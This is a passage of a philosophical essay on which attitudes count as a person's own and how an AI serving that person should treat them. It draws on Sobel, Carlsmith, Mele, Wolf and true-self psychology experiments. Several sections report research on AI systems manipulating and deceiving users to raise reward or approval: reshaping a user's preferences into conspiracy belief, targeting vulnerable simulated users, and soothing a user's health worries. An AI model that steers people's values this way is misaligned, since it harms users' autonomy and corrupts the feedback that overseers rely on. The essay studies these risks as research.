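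Philosophers writing about ideal advisers try to supply this connection. An ideal adviser is a better-informed version of a person, like the one Railton uses to identify a person's good. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two options was the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both. Sobel defends the approach against the challenge in David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005).

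In Enoch's example, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery if you want to know the time, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make the reading wrong. Similarly, if things are good for Carla because she wants them, it is unclear why her uninformed wants need correcting. Enoch suspects that the only natural reason to correct them is that we already believe in a right answer that doesn't depend on what she wants.

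Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate understanding of what their options would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but love it once they try it. To find out which flavour of ice cream a person likes best, testers might have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can have good reasons for these steps without thinking that one flavour is best whatever she likes. Sobel also thinks that someone who wanted to rig a theory to reach familiar answers would be unlikely to choose a standard whose results are so hard to discover.

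*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a rejoinder to Sobel, again points out that philosophers who base values on our responses rarely let all our actual responses count. But Sobel has a good answer to the narrower question of why Carla's AI should care what she would want if she knew more. Carla is comparing two jobs as she imagines them, and she will have to live with one of them as it really is.

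Sobel's answer supports only some kinds of extrapolation. The testers clean the woman's palate without changing her sense of taste. Similarly, telling Carla about the schools abroad improves her picture of the job, but making her more ambitious, or more like the person she wishes she were, changes the person who is judging it. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how much its roles in a theory can differ. In CEV, the clauses about knowing more and about being the people we wished we were need separate justifications, and Sobel's reply supports only the first.

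Extrapolation might not settle Carla's choice anyway. Yudkowsky says that taking account of people's wish to be better can make their extrapolated wishes either more or less predictable. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But uncertainty about what kind of person to become may spread to hundreds of other decisions. Carla's uncertainty about how much her career should matter could easily be of this kind.

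### Galaxy Joe

Having full information may change a person a great deal. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out that no human mind could hold all the relevant facts, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny machines like mirrors, with light bouncing between them in enormously complex patterns. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and admits that he can't explain its appeal. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien.

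Frankfurt's and Watson's tests don't help Galaxy Joe find out. He can be wholehearted about his mirrors, satisfied with his desire for them and certain that they are worth having.

Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written an instruction to maximise paperclips into a particular slot. They could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the instruction was still there. People have no such slot, and the nearest equivalent a theory of identification could find, what a person stands behind, would be partly blank. Carla's would contain two commitments and a vague range of weights. If an AI kept these fixed while improving everything else about her, many different galaxy-sized Carlas could result, all keeping both commitments but disagreeing about which job she should take.

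Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure for idealising someone, and finds problems with all of them:

- The facts alone might single out a procedure, such as giving the person full information. But information doesn't tell people how to resolve conflicts between things they want for their own sake, and they may reach different conclusions if they learn the facts in a different order.
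- The AI could use whichever procedure the person actually favours. But people may be torn between procedures, and some would favour one that locked in their false beliefs.
- The AI could use the procedure that the person's idealised self would favour. This is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what that self is like.

The circular option is not made harmless by requiring only that the idealised self approve of the procedure that produced it, because a person brainwashed into maximising paperclips could sincerely describe the brainwashing as an awakening.

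More ordinary influences raise the same difficulty. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would turn him into one too. If he read it, he would think he had discovered a better way to live, but he now regards that change as close to brainwashing. Knowing exactly how he would react doesn't tell him whether an AI should include the novel when it works out what he would want.

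Carlsmith still thinks hypothetical selves can be useful advisers. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would spend its life eating bricks, so he can safely conclude that doing so would be a mistake. But he thinks actual people have to decide how much to defer to such advisers, and that in deciding they partly create their values. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend could simply reject that self.

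On his view, if Carla's AI managed to reach her on the plane, she might decide then how much her career matters to her rather than report a weight she already had. One could object that if the AI could have predicted her answer, the answer already existed before she gave it. Carlsmith would say that a prediction is just one more fact she can respond to, but she can respond to it only if the AI tells her the prediction before acting on it.

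### A starting set, a veto and a limit

A theory of identification doesn't supply the weights, but it can still help an AI decide which attitudes to extrapolate from. Suppose Carla once missed most of her son's birthday dinner because she couldn't stop checking her work email. Attending to the dinner scores 8 for family and 5 for career, and checking email scores 6 and 7, so an AI that learned from her behaviour would conclude that her weight on family was below 0.5 and accept the job abroad. If Carla disowns the compulsion and the AI therefore ignores that evening, her weight on family could still be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.8, and the AI avoids a false conclusion. Huck's case is a reason not to treat every disowned motive this way.

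Identification could also give a person a veto. A veto needs only a yes or a no, so a theory can provide one without ranking anything. Suppose an AI's extrapolation of Yusuf favours leaving his elderly father in someone else's care. Yusuf stands firmly behind looking after his father, so the AI doesn't arrange it. This reverses the arrangement in CEV, where people's extrapolated selves hold the veto. But people would also veto some good advice. Marta would veto the rehearsals, and Huck would veto his afternoons with Jim, at least until someone talked to them about it.

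The veto applies to particular recommendations, but a designer could also limit how far an AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky measures that distance by how hard the result would be to explain, but the designer could instead measure it by how much of what the person now stands behind would survive. If an extrapolated Carla no longer cared about her children, it would be hard to claim that an AI following her wishes was still acting for Carla.

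The AI would have to measure this distance from the actual person, not just check that each step was acceptable to the version before it. Suppose, for illustration, that each step preserves 97% of what the previous version stood behind. After 50 steps, only about 22% would remain (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22), although no single step looked alarming. Carlsmith similarly says he would readily listen to a ghostly version of himself that could travel anywhere in space and time but was not much smarter than he is. He trusts such ghosts less as they build civilisations and start to value things he can't understand.

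Such a limit would also protect a person's mistakes. Carlsmith objects to treating people's present views about how to idealise them as infallible. But a designer can adopt the limit without claiming that the person is right, because it concerns only how far an AI may go in that person's name, even if going further might lead to a better life.

It would still be hard to set the limit. Neither Frankfurt nor Watson gives a reason to require that 90% of what a person stands behind remain, rather than half. The percentage also depends on how much each attitude counts. If Carla's love for her children counted the same as her fondness for her garden, an extrapolated Carla could lose either one and seem equally close to the original.

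## Whether it matters how an attitude was formed

A limit on extrapolation would keep an AI close to what a person endorses now, however they came to endorse it. If somebody had secretly given Carla a new ambition last month, the limit would protect that ambition just as it would protect her love for her children.

Under structural theories, whether a person identifies with an attitude depends only on how their present attitudes fit together, while historical theories add a condition on how the attitudes arose. Knutzen associates the structural approach with Frankfurt and the historical one with Gerald Dworkin and John Christman. Dworkin says that autonomous people can reflect on their desires and accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences, but that they also need "procedural independence", which coercion and manipulation destroy. Christman asks, roughly, whether someone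 would disavow an attitude on learning how they acquired it.

### Ann and Beth

In "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), Frankfurt accepted that his view implies a man may be morally responsible for acting on desires that someone else implanted in him, if he identifies with them. Frankfurt considered it irrelevant how the man came to identify with them.

*Demystifying the Deep Self View* supports the focus on a person's actual mental states with another kind of example that Frankfurt made famous. A woman does something wrong of her own accord, unaware that somebody could have used a chip in her brain to make her do it if she hadn't. The chip doesn't excuse her, because it played no part in what she did. But if that person had used the chip a year earlier to give her the values she acted on, it would help to explain her act, and a structural theorist would need some other reason to ignore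 it.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two equally gifted philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann values philosophy above everything else and works at it constantly, while Beth enjoys it but cares about many other things. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has specialists study Ann, secretly give Beth the same values, and remove the ones that compete with them. Beth now thinks philosophy matters most and, on reflection, fully approves of this. She passes every structural test that Ann passes. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth is not, because the change bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her own values.

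A structural theorist can reply that Ann's values have causes outside her too. Perhaps her parents' arguments at dinner and a book a teacher lent her shaped them. She couldn't have chosen all her values, since she would have needed some values to choose by. If outside causes disqualified a value, nobody would have values of their own.

This reply rules out any theory that requires people to create themselves, but it doesn't show that all outside causes are alike. Ann could compare philosophy with other things she loved and might have given it up. The specialists removed the attachments Beth would have used to make that comparison. But the difference is one of degree, because a strict childhood can also leave a person with little to compare.

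A person's history can also count against them. Greenspan describes deciding, when she was a smoker, that she needed to smoke while she wrote a paper. If she stopped minding by shutting out the drawbacks, she would have made herself a willing addict. It would be odd to excuse her because her attitude had a suspicious origin when she produced it herself.

Suppose Mele is right that Beth's new values don't make her work truly her own. On Heathwood's theory of welfare, the work is still good for her if it appeals to her, whatever made it appealing. If she tells her assistant to turn down a walking holiday so that she can finish a chapter, the assistant should do so. Her history could therefore keep an attitude out of A, the set that makes acts attributable to her, without keeping it out of I or T.

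### An AI that changes what it serves

The dean needed specialists to change Beth's values. An AI that talks to her every day could do it alone. If its designers had told it to satisfy whatever she endorses, it would also have an incentive to change her values, because it could succeed by leading her to endorse things that are easy to get instead of getting her what she already endorses.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this incentive mathematically. Researchers usually model a person's preferences as one fixed function that scores outcomes. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's cognitive state θ, which the AI's actions can change. One natural objective is to add up the scores that the person would give at each step:

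U = Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is what the AI does and θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step *t*.

In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates this and scores it at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at 100. Over *H* steps, the total from always showing them is

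−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2),

so influencing Bob pays from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where the person can change only once and can't change back. If the average score the AI can achieve after the change is higher than any it can achieve without it, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy includes making the change. The person's initial objection is a cost that the AI pays once, while the gain recurs.

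Counting only Bob's final preferences, or only his initial ones, doesn't solve the problem. If only his final preferences count, manipulating him is worthwhile even when there is just one step. If only his initial preferences count and he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best strategy is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that counted only his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

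They compare eight objectives and conclude that each either risks objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows a strategy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the only strategy it allows is doing nothing. They list Yudkowsky's CEV among the objectives that privilege one set of preferences, which work well only if designers choose the right set.

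Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe a case in which the influence looks desirable. Bob might hate his first violin lesson and love all the later ones. The pattern of scores therefore doesn't show which of his preferences should count. Structural theories face the same difficulty with Ann and Beth, whose attitudes have the same structure but were formed differently.

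Some evidence suggests that training can produce such influence. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded language models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can reward manipulation, but not how often the manipulation would work on real people.

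Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of them work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't true to their own values, or act against those values. In one illustration, an assistant subtly pressures someone who cares about a forest to think that economic needs should come first. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for any of these effects.

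In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they approved of those with moderate or severe potential more often than average. An AI that treated approval as endorsement would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from these ratings. Sharma and colleagues could rarely tell whether a user's values had really changed, but some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

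*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalisation could gradually shift users' preferences towards a system's own objectives, which it calls "preference laundering". *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI can shape what people want, the less their purchases and engagement reveal about their welfare. It recommends stronger safeguards when an AI has more of this influence, including reflective endorsement. But a sufficiently persuasive AI could also change what people endorse on reflection.

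Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, combine a test of endorsement with limits on influence. Their endorsement test asks whether the person approves of what happened, judged by the preferences they end up with. By itself, the dean's treatment of Beth would pass. But they also compare her expected preferences at each time *t* with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two, they require

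Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*,

where δ limits how far her preferences may be from the baseline at any one time and *B* is a total budget.

The sum counts a change at every step it lasts. If each step is a day, a craving that moves someone 0.1 from the baseline and fades after a day would use 0.1 of the budget, while a love of music that moves them equally far and lasts 1,000 days would use 100. Kanwal and Tran can avoid penalising good teaching by choosing a different baseline, and they suggest a human tutor for education. If the tutor would have produced the same love of music, the distance is zero. But someone then has to decide which influences are normal enough to serve as a baseline.

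### JoJo's upbringing

In 1987, Susan Wolf introduced JoJo, the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. JoJo spends his childhood at his father's side and comes to share his father's values. Nobody would choose this influence as a baseline. As an adult, JoJo sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer is a resounding yes.

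Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for what he does, though his acts express his deep self, because she thinks his upbringing left him unable to recognise right and wrong. She therefore also requires a responsible person's deep self to be sane, in the sense of having this ability. She doesn't excuse JoJo just because he couldn't choose his upbringing, since nobody can. Her condition is not strictly historical, because an illness that left him with the same inability would excuse him just as well.

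Wolf expected readers to agree that JoJo isn't responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested this on students at Bowling Green State University. Each student read one of three descriptions, with 30 students per description, and rated how blameworthy JoJo was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). In all three descriptions, JoJo firmly endorses his way of life.

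| What the description said about JoJo's past | Average blame |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 |
| He grew up in his father's isolated country | 4.77 |
| He grew up there, then spent a year abroad seeing leaders treat people well | 4.93 |

The difference of about one point between the first two averages was statistically significant (p = 0.023). The year abroad made no significant difference, which surprised Faraci and Shoemaker because they had expected blame to rise with his exposure to other values. They also wondered whether their groups were too small to detect an effect.

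These results are awkward for Wolf, because no student who read about the isolated childhood thought JoJo entirely blameless. They are also awkward for a purely structural theory, because his childhood lowered the ratings even though his endorsement was equally firm in every version. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that attributability could come in degrees, so that JoJo's acts are his own, but less fully. They also think he may not know what morality demands but still be able to learn it. In *Cruel Jokes and Normative Competence* (2018), Shoemaker later argued against holding people responsible if they lack the capacity to grasp or respond to moral norms. That would excuse JoJo only if he lacks this capacity and is not merely ignorant.

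The students answered only a question about blame. Suppose a revolution sends JoJo into exile, where he can no longer hurt anyone and an AI runs his household. If he has a toothache, treating it is good for him regardless of how he became cruel, and he may refuse treatment as any competent patient may.

He also wants to wear his father's uniform every day, because it expresses the kind of power he still admires. The wish comes from the same ideal that led him to torture people. If Wolf is right, he isn't responsible for acting on that ideal. But wearing the uniform delights him and harms nobody, so his AI should order him a new one when it wears out. An attitude can therefore belong in I and T even if the person can't be blamed for acting on it. Ruth's disgust was the reverse case, because she was to blame for acting on it and her AI should not promote it.

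A defender of unity could agree with the students and keep JoJo's ideal in A. But small children would still be a counterexample, because their wishes can count before we hold them fully responsible for acting on them.

### The deferential wife

In "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), Thomas Hill describes a wife devoted to serving her husband. She wears the clothes he prefers and moves wherever he finds a more attractive job, treating her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. She forms few interests of her own and puts those second to his. Nobody forces her to live like this, and she is happy and proud to do it well.

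Her deference looks fully attributable to her, because she endorses it, thinks it right and acts on it every day. Hill sees a moral fault in attitudes like hers, because a servile person fails to appreciate her own rights. This criticism applies to her as well as to whoever taught her to think this way. A historical theorist might hesitate to attribute the deference to her if she grew up hearing that good women have no plans. But Hill's description would still fit a woman who had reached the same view with little pressure from anyone.

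It is harder to say whether the deferential wife's life is good for her. If serving her husband appeals to her, Heathwood must count it as good for her when she does it well. An objective-list theorist can say that she is missing friendships and achievements that would make her life better. A value-fulfilment theorist can add that she has few values to fulfil apart from her husband's. All three could agree about how she came to be deferential, but that wouldn't settle their disagreement about what makes a life go well.

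Suppose she asks an AI to find the couple a house near her husband's new job, 300 miles from her only close friend. She understands what she is giving up, so the AI should look for the house. But it shouldn't infer that her own wishes don't matter. It could ask where she would like to live if her husband had no preference, and mention that a town slightly further from his office has a direct train to her friend. She may choose that town, or she may say that he would dislike the longer drive.

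Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention helps to prevent manipulation but also protects preferences that already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They say that an AI may have to intervene in such cases to preserve people's agency. The same difficulty applies to the deferential wife. If she would have stayed deferential without the AI, helping her to form ambitions of her own would use up the AI's influence budget, while encouraging her to go on as before would use almost none of it.

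The alternative is to disregard the attitudes that came from a sexist upbringing. The AI would then need to know what she would want if she had grown up differently, and in that life she might have married someone else or not at all. Choosing between idealised versions of a person is already hard when they all start from the same life, and it would be harder here. An AI that set her wishes aside because she was taught that they count for little would also be giving them little weight, much as her upbringing did.

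### Excusing people and overruling them

Historical conditions on blame usually help people whose attitudes have a bad history. If we are unsure how much the specialists did to Beth, we can be lenient when she neglects an old friend. A similar condition on a value target would usually hurt her. An AI that ignored her devotion to philosophy because it was implanted might cancel a conference she longed to attend. The dean had already replaced her values without asking her, and the AI would also deny her a say in how to live by the new ones.

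Who or what caused a change in values also matters more for setting an AI's target than for assigning blame. If a blow to the head had given Beth the same values, it would also have bypassed her judgement, so Mele's reason for doubting her autonomy would still apply. But unlike a blow to the head, an AI that counts each of Beth's new satisfactions as a success gains from changing her values, so its designers have a special reason to care about changes that the AI itself produces.

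Structural theorists can accept this without changing their account of which values are Beth's. They can say that manipulating her wrongs her even if she ends up with values of her own, and add a ban on manipulation to the other constraints outside T. This is sensible, but if the AI scores better when she is easier to satisfy, it will still gain from any influence the ban doesn't cover. The designers could also give the AI no credit for satisfying attitudes it changed without her informed agreement. Those attitudes would still count when Beth made a decision based on them.

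Christman's test would add the useful step of telling people how their attitudes arose. The users who disowned their AI-drafted messages show that people sometimes reject an influence once they notice it. But Beth might thank the dean instead, and the specialists could even have made sure that she would. Her gratitude wouldn't show that he had treated her well, but if she knows what happened and still wants to attend the conference, the AI has no good reason to stop her.

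Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. She might simply have changed her mind. But in one version of the story, the assistant has learned that it gets better results by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice's request and her present attitudes could be the same in both cases. If the assistant has been soothing her worries in this way, it should tell her so before it asks whether she still wants the food.

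## Whether anyone else can tell which attitudes are a person's own

Alice's assistant can ask her whether she identifies with her plan to eat well or her wish for fast food. But an AI will often have to infer what people identify with from their messages, their purchases and what others say about them, and its developers may train it to do this using human judgments. Those judgments help only if people can tell which attitudes are someone else's own. Psychologists have studied this by asking about another person's "true self", the part that seems deepest and most authentic. That is an everyday phrase, and it may not refer to what Frankfurt or Watson had in mind.

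### Changes for the better

In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments suggesting that people tend to see whatever they think is good as part of other people's true selves. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of these experiments with 803 Americans recruited online, compared with 130 and 201 people in the original samples.

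In the first experiment, participants read about people who had changed. Four changes were morally good, four were bad and four were neutral. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or from neither. In the replication, they attributed an average of 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, but 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. When someone recovered from alcoholism, 65% of participants attributed the change to the true self, compared with 35% when someone became an alcoholic.

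The effect size is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that the type of change explains after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. It was 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.20 in the replication, so the effect is probably real but smaller than it first seemed. But participants were about equally likely to see the true self in good and bad changes in how someone treated a romantic partner. For a boss, the pattern reversed, with 59% seeing the true self in a change for the worse and 44% in a change for the better. Participants also traced more than half of the bad changes to the true self, so they clearly don't think that everyone is good deep down.

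The second experiment used changes that divide liberals and conservatives. Four went in a direction that conservatives tend to favour, such as from atheism to religion, and four in a direction that liberals tend to favour, such as from sexism to a belief in equality. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far the person's true self had emerged in each change. The replication produced these averages:

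| Participants | Changes liberals favour | Changes conservatives favour |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Each group saw more of the true self in the changes it approved of. The effect size for this interaction was 0.04 in the original experiment but 0.35 in Lee and Feldman's replication. The reason for the difference is unclear, but they used a different rating scale and collected their data eight years after the original paper came out.

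Neither experiment tests endorsement directly, because the stories don't mention whether the people who changed approve of their new attitudes. Newman, Bloom and Knobe's third experiment comes closer. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports that some participants read about a man who feels distaste for gay people but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desires other men but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to say that the first man's belief was part of his true self and the second man's was not, while conservatives tended to say the reverse. Lee and Feldman left this experiment out because it touched on religion, so their replication doesn't cover the result that bears most closely on Frankfurt's theory.

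### Jim and Sandra

Watson and Lewis both think that people approve, on reflection, of what they value, but Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder (2009) found that ordinary speakers don't consistently use the word "value" that way.

Participants read one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, Jim believes he should favour his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on that. In both stories, he wishes he could stop feeling the pull. On Watson's or Lewis's account, neither pull is one of Jim's values. But participants tended to say that the second Jim valued equality and that the first did not value discrimination.

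Newman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 54 students, who rated whether Jim "actually values" what he feels drawn to, from 1 for strong agreement to 9 for strong disagreement. Students agreed more when he was drawn to equality (an average of 4.41) than when he was drawn to discrimination (6.63), a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. They also agreed more that Jim's true self drew him towards equality (4.07) than towards discrimination (5.63). Their ratings of his feelings and beliefs hardly differed between the stories, and in a statistical analysis only the true-self ratings helped explain the difference in what they thought he valued. The sample was small, and this kind of analysis can't establish that students' beliefs about his true self came before their judgments of what he valued.

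Newman and colleagues found a similar pattern in judgements about weakness of will, in an experiment with 139 adults. Participants tended to call a professional assassin weak-willed if he decided to give up killing and then killed for money anyway, with an average rating of 5.73 out of 9. The average fell to 2.74 if he decided to go on killing but couldn't bring himself to do it, although he had gone against his own decision just as much.

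These results cast doubt on a common argument for endorsement. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Like that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, her true self seems entirely on the side of giving it up, and many philosophers have explained this by pointing out that she rejects the craving. In Knobe's reversed case, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, but Knobe thinks people will tend to see the aversion as part of her true self.

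If he is right, the original case doesn't show that endorsement marks what is a person's own, because the craving is both unendorsed and for something bad. To separate the two explanations, Knobe describes a student who is drawn to one university subject but believes on reflection that she should concentrate on another. She stays up at night reading about the first and always decides that this is a mistake. Neither subject is better, so only her endorsement distinguishes them. According to Knobe, most people think the unreflective attraction is more truly hers. He gives no figures for this in his post, so it deserves less weight than the experiments.

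He suggests that philosophers were misled by a correlation. The urges that people completely reject are often urges to do something bad, so a test based on endorsement and a test based on goodness usually agree. An AI trained mostly on stories about addicts and people with violent tempers could make the same mistake. It might seem to have learned to respect people's higher-order wishes when it had really learned to side with whatever its trainers approved of. Cases like Marta's would help show the difference, because she is ashamed of a harmless love of singing.

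### A bias or part of the concept

One could read the pattern as a bias, in which people's moral views distort their perception of a psychological fact about which attitudes are Jim's own. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe discusses the more general idea that our ability to understand other minds is entirely non-moral but that something else interferes with it.

Developers could then try to correct the distortion. Suppose that people's ratings follow

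J = e + b · g,

where J is how strongly an observer thinks an attitude is the person's own, e is what the psychological evidence supports, g is how good the observer thinks the attitude is, and b is the strength of the bias. The two stories about Jim are meant to keep e the same and change only g. If a typical student would rate equality 10 points better than discrimination, the difference of 2.22 in their judgements would make b about 0.22. An AI could ask observers for their moral opinion of each attitude and subtract that part of their answer. The 10 points are invented, and a real correction would also need some independent measure of identification to check the results against.

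Balancing the observers wouldn't be enough. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the averages in the replication would be 5.84 for changes liberals favour and 5.76 for changes conservatives favour, but these look impartial only because the two groups' opposite biases cancel out. Balancing adds no information about the person who changed, and it leaves in place any bias that both groups share, such as their likely agreement that recovering from alcoholism is good.

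Alternatively, the ordinary concept of a true self may itself be evaluative, so that to call an attitude part of someone's true self is partly to call it good. Liberals and conservatives who disagree about a man's true self could then both be using the concept correctly while disagreeing about what is good. Subtracting their moral views from their judgments would remove part of what they meant.

An AI that learned this concept from human judgments would need a view about what is good before it could tell which attitudes were a person's own, so people would no longer set the standard for sorting their own desires. It would probably act on Huck's sympathy and disregard Ruth's disgust, because most observers today think racism is wrong. But how it treated Lynn, who doesn't want to act on her desires for women, would depend on whether liberals or conservatives had trained it.

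An evaluative concept of what is truly a person's own includes goodness, but it may not bring the three roles closer together. The experiments mostly vary whether an attitude is morally good, which can differ from whether satisfying it is good for the person. Observers might readily agree that Ines's true self gives money to the malaria charity, but their agreement wouldn't make giving it any better for her.

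The experiments don't settle which reading is correct. Lee and Feldman's participants judged liberal and conservative changes one after another and still favoured their own side. If they were just making a slip, we might expect them to have noticed it, though perhaps they never compared their answers. Observers may instead be trying to be charitable. To make sense of someone who is torn, they may assume that he has other, unmentioned attitudes that favour what is good. The concept would then be purely psychological, and their judgements would be guesses about the rest of his mind. An AI could make similar guesses when it knew little about a person, as long as it gave them up when it learned more.

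Frankfurt could reply that he defines identification by a person's higher-order attitudes and never meant to describe how people ordinarily talk. He can accept that most observers use a different concept. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that human judgments about the true self are poor training data for an AI meant to follow his theory. He would also need to support the theory without relying on our intuitions about the unwilling addict.

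### How language models read motives

The closest experiments with language models concern motives and intentions rather than the true self. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story that two human samples, of 125 and 742 people, had already judged. In the story, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to his hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated his character and motives, with 200 simulated respondents for each version of the story.

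The models broadly agreed with people about which choices showed good character, but they explained those choices differently. These are the average differences on a six-point scale:

| Motive attributed to the doctor | Models' rating minus humans' rating |
|---|---|
| Helping others | +1.13 |
| Duty | +0.70 |
| Self-interest | −0.91 |
| Harming the colleague | −1.07 |

People in the smaller human sample rated a doctor's desire to help others about the same whether he reported the fraud or kept quiet (a difference of −0.01). Every model's ratings were higher when he reported it, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

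*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found a similar tilt in Google's Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models. Gemma rated a doctor who kept quiet lower than people did on every motive, including the good ones, so the tilt isn't a general tendency to judge people kindly.

Wu and Shi also used linear probes on Gemma, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something. They put the probe readings and the model's own ratings on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state a motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. For a doctor who reported the fraud internally, concern for others had a probe reading of 0.05 but a rating of 0.79. Duty had a reading of 0.69 and a rating of 1.18. The wish to harm the colleague had a reading of 0.10 and a rating of −0.02, which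 is not a reliable difference.

So Gemma seems to exaggerate good motives in its answers, but it doesn't seem to represent malice that it then leaves out. Getting a model to report what it represents might therefore correct the exaggeration without making it mention malice more often. Gemma can represent malice when a story gives a reason for it. In a related story about an insurance employee, it mentioned hostile motives in at most 1% of its free-text answers, while people mentioned them in 8.5% to 16.3% of theirs. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

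These findings don't show that models treat what is good in a person as part of the true self, because a motive need not belong to the true self. But they suggest how an AI could misread a person. Suppose a real doctor reported a colleague only because the rules required it, and hated doing it. An assistant that credited him with a deep concern for patients might sign him up to spend his weekends on a patient-safety campaign.

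Training may strengthen such patterns. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested language models on the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. Across 80 moral scenarios, models with only their initial training showed little sign of the effect, and fine-tuned versions showed significantly more. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which Sripada and Sara Konrath found that judgements about an agent's self helped to explain the effect in people. Researchers could therefore usefully test whether fine-tuning also changes models' judgements about the self.

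### What people say and what they click on

An AI could avoid relying on observers by looking at people's own preferences. Revealed preferences are those we infer from what people do, and stated preferences are those they report when asked. Someone who clicks on every angry post but says in a survey that she wants fewer of them has a revealed preference for angry posts and a stated preference against them. The stated preference may seem to be the one she identifies with, and the revealed preference a mere craving.

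Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues published a preregistered audit of Twitter in 2025. They compared posts that the platform's algorithm had selected to maximise engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies, with posts that the same users would have seen in reverse chronological order, and asked the users about both sets. The algorithm favoured emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm had chosen for them.

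Milli and colleagues then worked out what users would see if the platform ranked posts by stated preference. The posts were less angry, less partisan and less hostile, but this ranking risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people mainly see views from their own side.

This is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want, but much weaker evidence about identification. A user who asks for fewer angry posts may be ashamed of enjoying them, or she may simply find them dull. She rejects one of her own motives only if she is ashamed, but she would give the posts the same low score either way. The echo chamber doesn't show that the ranking misread anyone either, because some people may wholeheartedly want to hear mostly from their own side. It does threaten their understanding of other people, but they may not have been thinking about that when they rated a post.

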